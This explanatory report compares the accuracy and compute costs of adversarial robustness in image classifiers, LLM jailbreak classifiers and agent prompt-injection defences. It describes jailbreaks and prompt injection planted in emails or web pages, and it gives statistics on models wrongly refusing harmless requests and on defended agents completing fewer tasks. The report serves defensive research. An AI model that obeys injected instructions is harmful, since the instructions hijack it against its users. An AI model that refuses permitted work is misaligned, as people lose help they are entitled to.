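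They also largely agree about what training does in practice. Tsipras and colleagues say that robust training may lower accuracy even on data for which an ideal classifier exists, because it stops models from using the fragile features that made them accurate. Yang and colleagues found that every robust method they tried on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy. They attribute the loss largely to poor generalization, meaning the models do much better on training images than on new ones. Their adversarially trained network got 99.8% of ordinary training images right but only 83.5% of test images, a drop of about 16 points, compared with 6 points for the standard network.

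If poor generalization causes the loss of accuracy, ordinary remedies for it should help. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, dropout raised one robust method's robust accuracy from 51.4% to 55.2% and its clean accuracy from 92.4% to 95.2%, compared with 96.7% for the best standard network. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the clean accuracy of robust models by less than two points.

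Better training and more data can remove part of the loss, but it is unclear whether they can remove all of it. Whichever theorem describes natural images better, an organisation choosing a model now has to accept the loss that existing methods produce.

### Choosing how much accuracy to give up

A developer can control the balance between the two accuracies. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's errors under attack into two groups. "Natural errors" are inputs that the model gets wrong even without an attack. "Boundary errors" are inputs that it gets right but that lie close enough to the boundary between categories for an attacker to push them across. Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each group:

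$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x')\big)\right]$$

The first term is the usual loss on the unaltered image. In the second, *D* measures how much the model's output *f* changes when the attacker replaces *x* with *x′*, whereas ordinary adversarial training compares the output on the altered image with the correct label. A higher β puts more weight on robustness.

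The paper illustrates the two extremes of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness with a line divided into stripes of width ε, whose correct labels alternate between positive and negative. A model that learns the stripes is always right on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can change every answer. A model that always answers "positive" is right only half the time, but no attack can change its answers. TRADES tends towards the first model as β falls and towards the second as β rises.

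Another way to adjust the balance is to run ordinary adversarial training with a smaller budget. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, tried both approaches on CIFAR-10 with the same network, a ResNet-18. They measured robust accuracy at 8/255 with 20 steps of PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
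|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.09% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, budget 1/255 | 93.09% | 20.50% |
| Adversarial, budget 2/255 | 91.11% | 28.68% |
| Adversarial, budget 4/255 | 88.51% | 36.57% |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 84.07% | 43.10% |
| TRADES, low weight on robustness (0.2) | 91.49% | 3.31% |
| TRADES, high weight on robustness (2.0) | 81.92% | 41.50% |

Gaining the first 20 points of robust accuracy lowers clean accuracy by only 2 points. Raising the training budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by another 4.4 points and adds only 6.5 points of robust accuracy. A deployer who wants some protection but cannot accept the full loss might therefore prefer a small training budget. TRADES with a low weight is a poor choice here, since training with a budget of 2/255 gives nearly the same clean accuracy and 25 points more robust accuracy.

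Giving robustness more weight in training does not always lower clean accuracy. When Yang and colleagues raised this weight, β, from 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 43.7% to 48.6% and clean accuracy stayed at about 85%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, however, raising β from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by almost two points without improving robustness.

Hybrids combine the outputs of a standard model and a robust one. Simply averaging the outputs is risky because, under attack, the standard model may be so confident in a wrong answer that it overrides the robust model. *MixedNUTS* (2024) describes a hybrid that rescales the models' output scores with a nonlinear formula before combining them. This hardly affects how often each model is right, but it changes how confident they are, and so which one prevails when they disagree. The developer chooses the formula's settings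 by searching through a list of candidates, without retraining either model.

On CIFAR-10 the hybrid has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. That is 1.5 points more clean accuracy and 4 points less robust accuracy than the most robust model on RobustBench, a much worse tradeoff than on CIFAR-100. Hybrids are also subject to the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because its bound covers every classifier, and two models with a rule for combining them are a single classifier.

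### Recent attempts to improve both accuracies

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 start from the idea that adversarial training handles difficult images badly. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, compared a robust model's output scores before and after attacks. The scores changed less on images where the attack succeeded than on images the model still got right, which is the opposite of what one would expect. They infer that training already makes the model insensitive enough on the images where the attack succeeds, but leaves the boundary between categories in the wrong place. Their method adds a penalty that makes the output change steadily as the image moves from its original to its attacked version.

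Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined training images in *Robust Alignment* that lie so close to the decision boundary that a perturbation a tenth of the usual maximum size can change the model's answer. When they weakened the attacks on these images during training, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy hardly changed. When they weakened the attacks on all the other images, much of the robustness disappeared. Full-strength attacks on the borderline images therefore seem to reduce clean accuracy while adding almost no robustness. Both of these methods improved clean and robust accuracy together on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), compared with four common forms of adversarial training. This supports the view that current methods cause some of the accuracy loss.

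Hou and Liu report a much larger improvement. Their network takes the expected perturbation budget as an additional input and adjusts its internal signals to suit, and they train it on attacks of many sizes. These are their results for ResNet-18, compared with adversarial training at 8/255:

| Dataset | Standard: clean | Adversarial training: clean / robust | Hou and Liu: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
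| CIFAR-10 | 95.09% | 84.07% / 43.10% | 93.85% / 45.16% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.42% | 55.62% / 20.10% | 70.71% / 20.34% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 60.40% | 51.50% / 36.76% | 54.99% / 34.01% |

On CIFAR-10 the loss of clean accuracy shrinks from 11 points to just over 1, and robustness improves slightly. On Tiny-ImageNet robust accuracy falls by almost three points, and with a larger network it falls from 39.61% to 21.82%.

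Even the CIFAR-10 result is less useful to a deployer than it looks. The clean accuracy appears to come from the network with its expected budget set to zero, and the robust accuracy from the same network with the budget set to 8/255. The operator does not know which inputs are adversarial, so has to choose a setting in advance and may not get both accuracies at once.

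## How much extra compute does robustness take?

Training a robust model with the usual ten attack steps takes about nine times as much compute as standard training of the same network. More efficient methods avoid much of this extra compute, but the most robust models also need bigger networks and far more data, which can increase the total compute thousands of times.

### Counting the passes

Training a network on a batch of images takes a forward pass, which computes its answers, and a backward pass, which computes how the loss would change with each weight. Each attack step in adversarial training adds another forward pass and a backward pass that computes how the loss would change with each pixel. If every pair of passes takes the same compute, training with *K* attack steps takes *K* + 1 times as much compute as standard training, or 11 times as much for ten steps. *Adversarial Training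 for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives this rule.

Bartoldson and colleagues get 9 from a finer count. A full backward pass costs about twice as much as a forward pass, because at each layer it computes the effect of changing the weights and the effect of changing the layer's inputs. An attack doesn't touch the weights, so it needs only half of this work. In units of one forward pass, standard training costs 3 per image and an attack step costs 2. Their method uses the TRADES loss, which compares the network's outputs on the original and altered images, and this adds a few more passes:

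| Part of one training round | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ten attack steps | 20 |
| Output on the original image, for the attack to compare against | 1 |
| Outputs on both images, for the loss | 2 |
| Full backward pass through both | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

Dividing 27 by 3 gives 9. With the plain adversarial loss, the same reasoning gives 1 + 2*K*/3, or 7.7 for ten steps.

The measured slowdown can fall between the two counts or below both. Shafahi and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 in 780 minutes with standard training and 5,418 minutes with seven attack steps. That is 6.9 times as long, while the finer count gives 5.7 and the simple rule gives 8. In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured 19.25 seconds for a standard epoch (one pass through the training data) and 123.85 seconds for an adversarial epoch with 20 steps. That is 6.4 times as long, while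 the finer count gives 14 and the simple rule gives 21.

This is probably because some work, such as loading images, happens once per batch regardless of the number of attack steps. This fixed work would have to take about 11 of the 19 seconds to explain the whole difference, which is plausible for small images on a fast graphics processor (GPU). Since organisations pay for GPUs by the hour, their bill may grow by a smaller factor than the number of operations.

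### Can the multiple reach 1,000?

Raff and colleagues give a much higher figure in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. Citing Mądry and colleagues, they write that a robust model can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much compute as a standard one. They put the cost of training a conventional model at up to $100,000. A robust version of a $100,000 model would cost $900,000 at nine times the price, and between $10 million and $100 million at their multiples.

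The number of attack steps alone cannot explain these multiples. A 100-fold increase in compute would require about 100 steps under the simple rule and about 150 under the finer one. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, which would multiply compute by at most 8 and 41, respectively. They don't give a compute multiple in their main text.

Mądry and colleagues did, however, make their CIFAR-10 network ten times wider. The compute in a convolutional layer grows with its number of inputs multiplied by its number of outputs, so the wider network needs roughly 100 times as much compute per pass. With the factor of 8 for the attack, the total is about 800 times as much. Robustness accounts for part of the increase from width, because they found that robust classification needs a larger network than standard classification does. When they trained very small networks against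 PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every image. But many organisations would choose a large network anyway, since extra width also improves ordinary accuracy.

The most robust models take thousands of times as much compute to train as an ordinary one. A forward pass through WideResNet-28-10, a common standard network, takes 10.5 billion FLOPs (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). Training it for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. Bartoldson and colleagues used over 10²¹ for their most robust model, more than 3,000 times as much. The attack accounts for only a factor of nine. The rest comes from a larger network and hundreds of millions of synthetic images. Raff and colleagues' estimate is reasonable for an organisation that wants record robustness, but at least ten times too high for one that wants a robust version of a network it already uses.

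### Cheaper training methods

Shafahi and colleagues removed nearly all the extra compute by using the backward pass that updates the weights to get the gradient for the pixels too, which takes almost no added computation. Their "free" method uses the pixel gradient to alter the images and trains on each batch *m* times in a row. To keep the number of weight updates constant, it divides the number of passes through the data by *m*. With *m* = 8, each image goes through eight attack steps before the next batch, as in PGD, but the network's weights change between steps.

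On CIFAR-10, free training took 785 minutes, only five more than standard training, and matched the robustness of seven-step adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower than the seven-step version's. On CIFAR-100, it beat the seven-step version on both clean and robust accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues also trained a robust ImageNet model in about two days on four GPUs, while earlier projects had used 53 and 128 GPUs. The model kept 40% accuracy under PGD attacks. These results predate AutoAttack, so the robust accuracies are probably a little high, but that applies to both methods compared.

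A simpler way to save compute is to use a single attack step, which takes 1.7 to 2 times as much compute as standard training. But this can cause a sudden collapse in robustness, known as catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes accuracy under multi-step attacks dropping to 0% within a few epochs, while accuracy under the single-step attack climbs rapidly. A single step produces a narrow set of altered images, and the network can learn to handle those without becoming robust to anything else. Mądry and colleagues had already seen networks fail this way at large perturbation budgets. The problem is milder at small budgets, because the loss is nearly linear there and one step finds almost the same images as many steps.

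Researchers have proposed many remedies for catastrophic overfitting, the collapse of robustness during single-step training. One is to start the attack from a random point. Another, N-FGSM, uses stronger noise and doesn't clip the change back to the budget, which prevents the collapse according to *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026). The cause is still under study. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to a drift in the weights. It is important to test these models regularly with a multi-step attack on a few hundred images, because the single-step score looks best just when the protection has gone.

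Developers can also attack fewer images. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attacked only a quarter of each batch, favouring images for which the correct category's score was close to that of its nearest rival. Choosing the quarter at random lowered accuracy under attack by almost eight points, so the selection matters. *Ignition Phase* instead skips the attack for the first 10 to 30 of 100 epochs, which shortens training by 8% to 25%. In this table, each arrow runs from full adversarial training to the cheaper method, and the accuracies are for CIFAR-10:

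| Method | Training time (minutes) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free training, *m* = 8 | 5,418 → 785 | 87.25% → 85.96% | 45.84% → 46.82% (PGD, 20 steps) |
| Attacking a selected quarter | 256 → 199 | 78.73% → 79.32% | 38.02% → 40.25% (PGD, 40 steps) |
| 20 standard epochs, then 80 adversarial | 206 → 172 | 70.16% → 72.97% | 36.23% → 36.21% (AutoAttack) |

Ye and colleagues describe their saving as nearly twofold, but it is 22%. Judging by the number of passes, training should take less than half as long, so fixed work probably offsets much of the gain here too.

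The accuracy results for the two smaller savings are less convincing than those for free training, because they come from comparisons with weak models, which are easier to match. Ye and colleagues' standard ResNet-18 had 89.27% clean accuracy, about six points below what other teams get from the same design. It also kept 11.55% accuracy under attack, while the other teams' models kept none. In *Ignition Phase*, the model given full adversarial training reached 36% accuracy under AutoAttack, ten points less than the ResNet-18 in *PRBench*.

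*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) replaces the attack with a calculation. The method uses the network's weights and active units to work out which directions of input change the network is most sensitive to, and penalises that sensitivity during training. This takes about as much compute as 2.8 attack steps. It matches 40-step training at very small perturbation budgets but falls behind at larger ones, and it was tested only on MNIST.

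Many organisations adapt a network that someone else has trained. The compute multiple then applies only to the adaptation, which is usually a small part of the total compute. Memory can still be an obstacle. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) adapted three pretrained transformers by updating only about 5% of their weights, those with the largest gradients under attack. One of the three reached higher robust accuracy than with full fine-tuning. The method reduces memory use enough to matter on a single GPU, but it saves no FLOPs because it still computes the full gradient.

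### How much robustness does more compute buy?

Two teams tried to measure how far extra training compute raises robust accuracy, both on CIFAR-10 and with WideResNets. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 models, varying the network's size, the number of attack steps, the loss, the length of training and the use of synthetic images. They took the best AutoAttack result at each level of compute and fitted the curve

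$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \times \text{FLOPs}^{0.01}$$

Using ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.02, which would raise it from 60% to 61.4%. Raising it from 60% to 70% would take roughly five million times as much compute.

The curve was a poor forecast. The largest runs in that study used around 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and the curve predicts about 62% for a run 20 or 30 times larger. A few months later, Bartoldson and colleagues reported 73.71% from a run of about that size. Much of the difference probably came from data. Debenedetti and colleagues had at most a million synthetic images, compared with 300 million for Bartoldson and colleagues, and had themselves noticed that models with extra images gained much more from compute. Their models may also have been undertrained, since their attempt to reproduce a published result of 63.58% reached only 59.92%.

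Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula that separates the size of the network from the amount of data:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

*L* is the loss, combining errors on ordinary and attacked images. *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training images. *E* is the loss that remains however large *N* and *D* become. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants fitted to the results, and *B* and *E* also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. With good synthetic images, it is most efficient to increase *N* and *D* at about the same rate.

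The previous record-holding network was too large, and trained on too little data, for the compute used. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size on more images and raised robust accuracy by about one percentage point.

The formula also implies a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level robustness, which is also about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs, about a billion times the compute of their record run. That is 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, and it assumes today's training methods, but the estimate would have to be too high by a factor of many thousands for scaling alone to be practical.

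The ceiling is below 100% because some attacked images no longer match their labels. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, tried to classify the 2,629 test images that the record model misclassified under attack. The team judged 727 of them invalid, either because no object was recognisable or because the picture now seemed to show something else. If people got all the other attacked images right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three colleagues are a small sample, but the result suggests that standard scores understate how robust the best models are.

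Nobody has clearly beaten 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2024. Scale has helped more on ImageNet, where the large transformer that Wang, Li and colleagues trained on web images has about nine points more robust accuracy than the best model on Bunzel's list. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a more optimistic result, averaged over random changes, masks and common image corruptions, which are much easier to resist than an attacker's best attempt. On that average, a tenfold increase in weights lowers the attack success rate by about 13 points. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) extends the study of defence compute to text classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights.

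### Costs that recur with every prediction

Adversarial training adds compute during training, but the finished network takes no more compute to run than a standard network of the same design. Running it takes more if the developer chose a bigger network to improve robustness. WideResNet-70-16, for example, takes 77.6 billion FLOPs per image, seven times as much as WideResNet-28-10. Developers can avoid part of this increase by training a smaller network for longer. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that halving the network's size while keeping the same loss takes only about 10% more training compute.

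Other defences work mainly at prediction time. Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Unlike adversarial training, it comes with a mathematical guarantee. If a share *p* of all possible noisy copies would get the winning category, and *p* is over one half, then no change of overall size below

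$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

The operator can only estimate *p* from a sample of copies, and a larger guaranteed range needs a larger sample. If 100 copies all agree, the operator can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 93.3%, which guarantees a range of 1.5σ. If 10,000 copies all agree, the operator can be equally confident that *p* is at least 99.93%, which guarantees a range of 3.2σ. Using 100 times as much compute per prediction therefore roughly doubles the largest range that can be guaranteed. Adding more noise also widens the range, but makes the images harder to classify.

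The guarantees have also been weak on large images. Shafahi and colleagues report that a 2019 version by Cohen and co-authors achieved 12% robust accuracy on ImageNet against changes roughly equivalent to 2/255 per pixel, half the usual limit.

Input purification uses a second network to clean each image before it reaches the classifier. This network is often a diffusion model, which generates or repairs an image by removing noise in several steps, each requiring a pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues used synthetic images from diffusion models that took between 5 and 20 steps, and the images were much more realistic with 20. If a purifier took 20 steps and each step used as much compute as running the classifier, every prediction would take 21 times as much compute as before.

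Defenses that add compute to every prediction can soon use more than adversarial training, which adds compute only once. Training WideResNet-28-10 adversarially for 200 epochs takes about 240 million more forward passes than standard training. Smoothing over 100 noisy copies of each image adds 99 passes to every prediction, so it exceeds that total after about 2.4 million predictions. A service that classifies 10,000 images a day would get there in eight months, and one that classifies a million a day in less than three days. Chatbots similarly need extra compute for every exchange when a separate classifier checks each one.

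Smoothing and purification therefore suit low-volume, high-stakes uses better than busy services. Some researchers see an advantage in using extra compute at prediction time, and *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that doing so can be worthwhile. An operator can decide how much compute to use on each input, and could reserve the more intensive procedure for suspicious or important cases.

### Falling compute prices

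An individual can already do adversarial training on small images. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues took about four days to train on a GPU of its time. At the speed measured in *Ignition Phase*, 100 epochs with 20 attack steps take under three and a half hours on one consumer GPU. The networks and schedules differ, so the two times are only roughly comparable.

As compute gets cheaper, robust training still takes the same multiple of standard training's compute, but the extra expense falls. Debenedetti and colleagues' longest runs took more than 16 days on four GPUs, or about 1,540 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, such a run would cost about $3,000, or $1,500 if the price halved. Cheaper compute does not make wrong answers less harmful, so for most image classifiers, lost accuracy is already a more serious objection to robust training than compute, and the gap should widen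 as prices fall.

The situation is different for developers who always spend their whole budget on the largest model they can afford. If adversarial training takes nine times the compute, they must cut network size, training data or both by a combined factor of nine. Cheaper hardware would let them train larger standard and robust models, but the cut would be just as large. For these developers, "free" or single-step adversarial training, or making the model robust only in a short final stage, would weaken the objection more than cheaper hardware would.

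## What does robustness cost in a language model?

Making an image classifier robust lowers its accuracy. In a language model, the more common problem is over-refusal, where the model refuses a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. Agents, which are models that use tools such as email or online banking on someone's behalf, may also complete fewer of their tasks. Many developers leave the model unchanged and add a separate check, which uses extra compute on every request.

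Anthropic's check for its Claude models is the best documented. The 2025 version increased compute by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic reports that the January 2026 version uses about 1% extra compute and has a refusal rate of 0.05%.

### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two language models added to Claude that were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One model checks the user's input. The other checks Claude's reply as it appears and can cut it off midway. To train them, the researchers wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content and had a language model generate examples of each.

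About 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours on the first prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused roughly 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable. The team then expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and switched to smaller classifiers. The improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, cut the success rate of a set of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It added the 0.38 points of refusals and 23.7% of compute given above. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, reports that a public demo ran for five days before anyone got the model to answer all eight forbidden questions, and that one team then did so with a universal jailbreak.

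The 23.7% figure estimates price, not FLOPs. Sharma and colleagues took 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, counted the tokens (short pieces of text) that each model would process, and multiplied by Anthropic's list prices. The average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so 97% of the classifiers' work was checking input. A service with short prompts and long answers would probably have a figure below 23.7%, since generating a token costs more than reading one.

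### Where the saving came from

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first made the system more expensive. They replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that checks each reply together with the prompt. Testers then found serious weaknesses about half as often, but the compute for the safeguard rose by 50%. The researchers reduced it again in two steps. In this table, a serious weakness is an attack that gets detailed answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions:

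| System | Compute for the safeguard (last generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack queries | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages: small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system: probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

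Both of the cheaper systems screen every exchange with something inexpensive and pass only the suspicious ones to a costlier classifier. If the screen costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second check costs *c*₂, and a share *e* of exchanges goes on to the second check, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

A false alarm at the first stage wastes some compute but doesn't bother the user, because the second stage makes the decision. The first stage can therefore be crude and flag too readily.

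In the first two-stage version, the screen was a model about a third the size of the second classifier, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier's compute, *c*₂, is 1, the average compute is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The final version instead screens with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes while writing its reply. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe takes about 377,000 FLOPs per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Because the probe adds almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, the average falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43. This matches the eightfold reduction in the paper.

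The abstract gives a larger figure, a 40-fold reduction, but its baseline is the exchange classifier, an intermediate design that used more compute than the system it replaced. The final system uses about 29 times less compute than the last generation (100 ÷ 3.5). Some of the reduction is also unrelated to two-stage screening, since a factor of three comes from a newer second classifier running on better-engineered software. Adding the small screen contributes a factor of about 1.8, and replacing it with the probe contributes about 8. The three factors multiply to about 43.

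The 1% figure comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which calculates it for traffic to one model, Claude Opus 4. It is consistent with the table. If the previous generation added 23.7%, then 3.5% of that is about 0.8%.

### Do the two refusal rates measure the same thing?

The two papers measured different things, although Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. Sharma and colleagues compared refusals with and without the classifiers on 5,000 conversations, so 0.38 points is 19 extra refusals, an increase that Anthropic calls statistically insignificant. Cunningham and colleagues ran the new system for a month in "shadow" mode, in which it records its decisions on live traffic without acting on them, and counted the share of queries it would have refused.

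Some of the differences make the successor look worse than it should. Its 0.05% includes requests that Claude would have refused anyway, and it covers all four kinds of weapon, while the 0.38 points covers only chemical weapons. Another difference makes the successor look better than it should, because the first paper counts conversations and the second counts queries. If a typical conversation contains five queries, a refusal rate of 0.05% per query would interrupt about 0.25% of conversations.

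The table above gives a fairer comparison, because the same team measured all four systems on live traffic. The previous generation refused 0.073% and the final system refused 0.050%, a drop of about a third. This comparison is still approximate, because the systems guarded different Claude models. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Most of the progress since the 2025 paper's measurement therefore seems to have come before the two-stage design, or from the change in what the researchers counted.

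For a million harmless requests, the published rates would mean roughly these numbers of wrong refusals:

| System | Published rate | Wrong refusals per million |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | 44% | 440,000 |
| 2025 improved version, all four kinds of weapon | 1.74% | 17,400 |
| 2025 improved version, chemical weapons only | 0.38 points | 3,800 |
| Last generation, as measured in 2026 | 0.073% | 730 |
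| 2026 final system | 0.05% | 500 |

The figures in the last two rows are probably a little high, because some of the refused requests on live traffic will have been real attempts to get weapons information. Either way, robustness reduces performance much less here than in an image classifier. The average accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 is 7.6 points, which means 76,000 extra mistakes per million images.

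Wrong refusals affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on questions about chemistry, so the classifiers will wrongly refuse a chemistry teacher much more often than someone asking for recipes.

### Is over-refusal the price of safety?

The prototype and its successors show that a developer can move a threshold to make a system more robust, but it then refuses more requests. This trade-off is hard to see across models from different developers. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests, and several almost never complied with harmful ones.

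This is good evidence that some developers accept far more over-refusal than they need to. It is weaker evidence that safety can be improved without increasing over-refusal, because a better-trained model can do well on both measures and still have to get worse on one to improve on the other.

There is also reason to expect that robust models will keep refusing some harmless requests. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports that the harmless requests a model wrongly refuses lie near the border between harmless and malicious requests in its internal representations. Training the model to refuse malicious requests near that border tends to make it refuse nearby harmless ones too. The paper proposes giving these borderline malicious examples less weight in training, but concludes that it remains difficult to make a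 model refuse malicious requests while still answering harmless ones.

### Adversarial training of language models

A developer can also train the model itself against attacks. This is awkward with text because a program can't change a word slightly, as it can a pixel's brightness, so it has to try many substitutions, each of which takes more passes through the model. Newer methods apply PGD to the numbers that represent the text inside the network, which can be changed slightly.

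He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, compared the costs on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, which they had adapted to tell positive film reviews from negative ones:

| Training | FLOPs per training step (trillions) | Clean accuracy | Success rate of the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 98% | 97% |
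| Attacks on the text | 3,750 | 100% | 58% |
| Attacks on internal representations | 167 | 95% | 2% |
| He and colleagues' cheaper version | 140 | 98% | 15% |

Attacking the internal representations takes less than a twentieth of the compute and protects the model much better. Generating the attacks takes about two-thirds of that compute, so training takes roughly three times as much as it would without them. For image classifiers, the usual multiple is nine. The threefold increase applies only to a short final stage of training, not to the enormous amount of compute used to build the model. Clean accuracy falls by three points, though, which more than doubles the error rate.

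Chat models seem to lose little general knowledge when trained for robustness. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) trained four open models of 7 to 8 billion weights with several methods. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by about three points at most. The experiments took at least 1,162 GPU-hours in total, which would cost about $2,300 at $2 per GPU-hour.

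Over-refusal varied far more between methods. Before adversarial training, Llama-3-8B answered all 40 harmless requests in the test, and 5% of attacks on it succeeded. One method reduced successful attacks to zero, but the model then answered only 26 of the 40 requests. Another reduced them to 1.25%, and the model still answered all 40. On Zephyr-7B, which was much easier to attack before training, one method stopped every attack without any over-refusal. Another let 12% of attacks through, and the model answered only 19 of the 40 requests.

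The choice of method evidently matters more than the level of robustness it achieves. But 40 requests are too few to show that a method rarely causes wrongful refusals. A model that wrongly refuses 7% of harmless requests would have about a one in twenty chance of answering all 40. That refusal rate is 140 times the one Anthropic reports for its classifiers. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also found large differences between methods. Its method trains an attacker and a defender against each other, and it kept general ability close to that of the original models, while a rival method reduced it noticeably.

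### Agents lose more

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in the emails, web pages or files that an agent reads. Defences against these attacks have had much greater drawbacks than Anthropic's classifiers. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how many ordinary tasks agents completed when not under attack, with and without ten defences.

PIGuard, a filter that removes suspicious text, lowered the share of tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4% on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent and capable model. DRIFT, which restricts the agent's actions to a plan based on the user's request, lowered it from 70.2% to 45.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Progent and ROPE, which also restrict the agent's actions, lowered it by at most 7 percentage points.

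The costlier defences did not always protect better. On GPT-4o-mini, attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded 52.4% of the time with no protection, 28.0% with PIGuard and 7.7% with Progent. However, CaMeL, the most effective defence overall, had the largest cost on four of the five models. *AgentSys* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports that no attack got past CaMeL but that the agent completed only 30% of its ordinary tasks.

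These losses happen because the agent gets information it needs through the same channel that the attacker uses. A filter that deletes suspicious text can also delete the details of a bill that the user wants paid. A system that decides in advance which actions to allow has trouble with a request like "do everything on my to-do list", because the right actions depend on what the list says. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that most could not support tasks that depend on what the agent reads along the way.

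Defences also require more compute. In the same survey, 18 of the 41 defences relied heavily on an additional language model. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that delay and energy use rise in proportion to the extra text a defence generates, and recommended that cost-sensitive services choose defences that generate little extra text.

Developers often cannot look up these costs. *The Price of Safety* (2026) notes that most papers on protecting an agent's memory report how often attacks succeed but not how the defence affects normal use. It cites an earlier test in which a detector's false alarms cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

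### More attacks in training, less protection

Training an agent on prompt injections would avoid the need for a separate filter, but training on more attacks doesn't guarantee a safer agent. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. They ran two automated attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, and retrained a separate copy of it on each tool's successful attacks. Under the most successful of three new attacks, the copy trained on 7,132 attacks was hijacked on 19 of 40 test tasks, while the copy trained on 4,282 was hijacked on 11.

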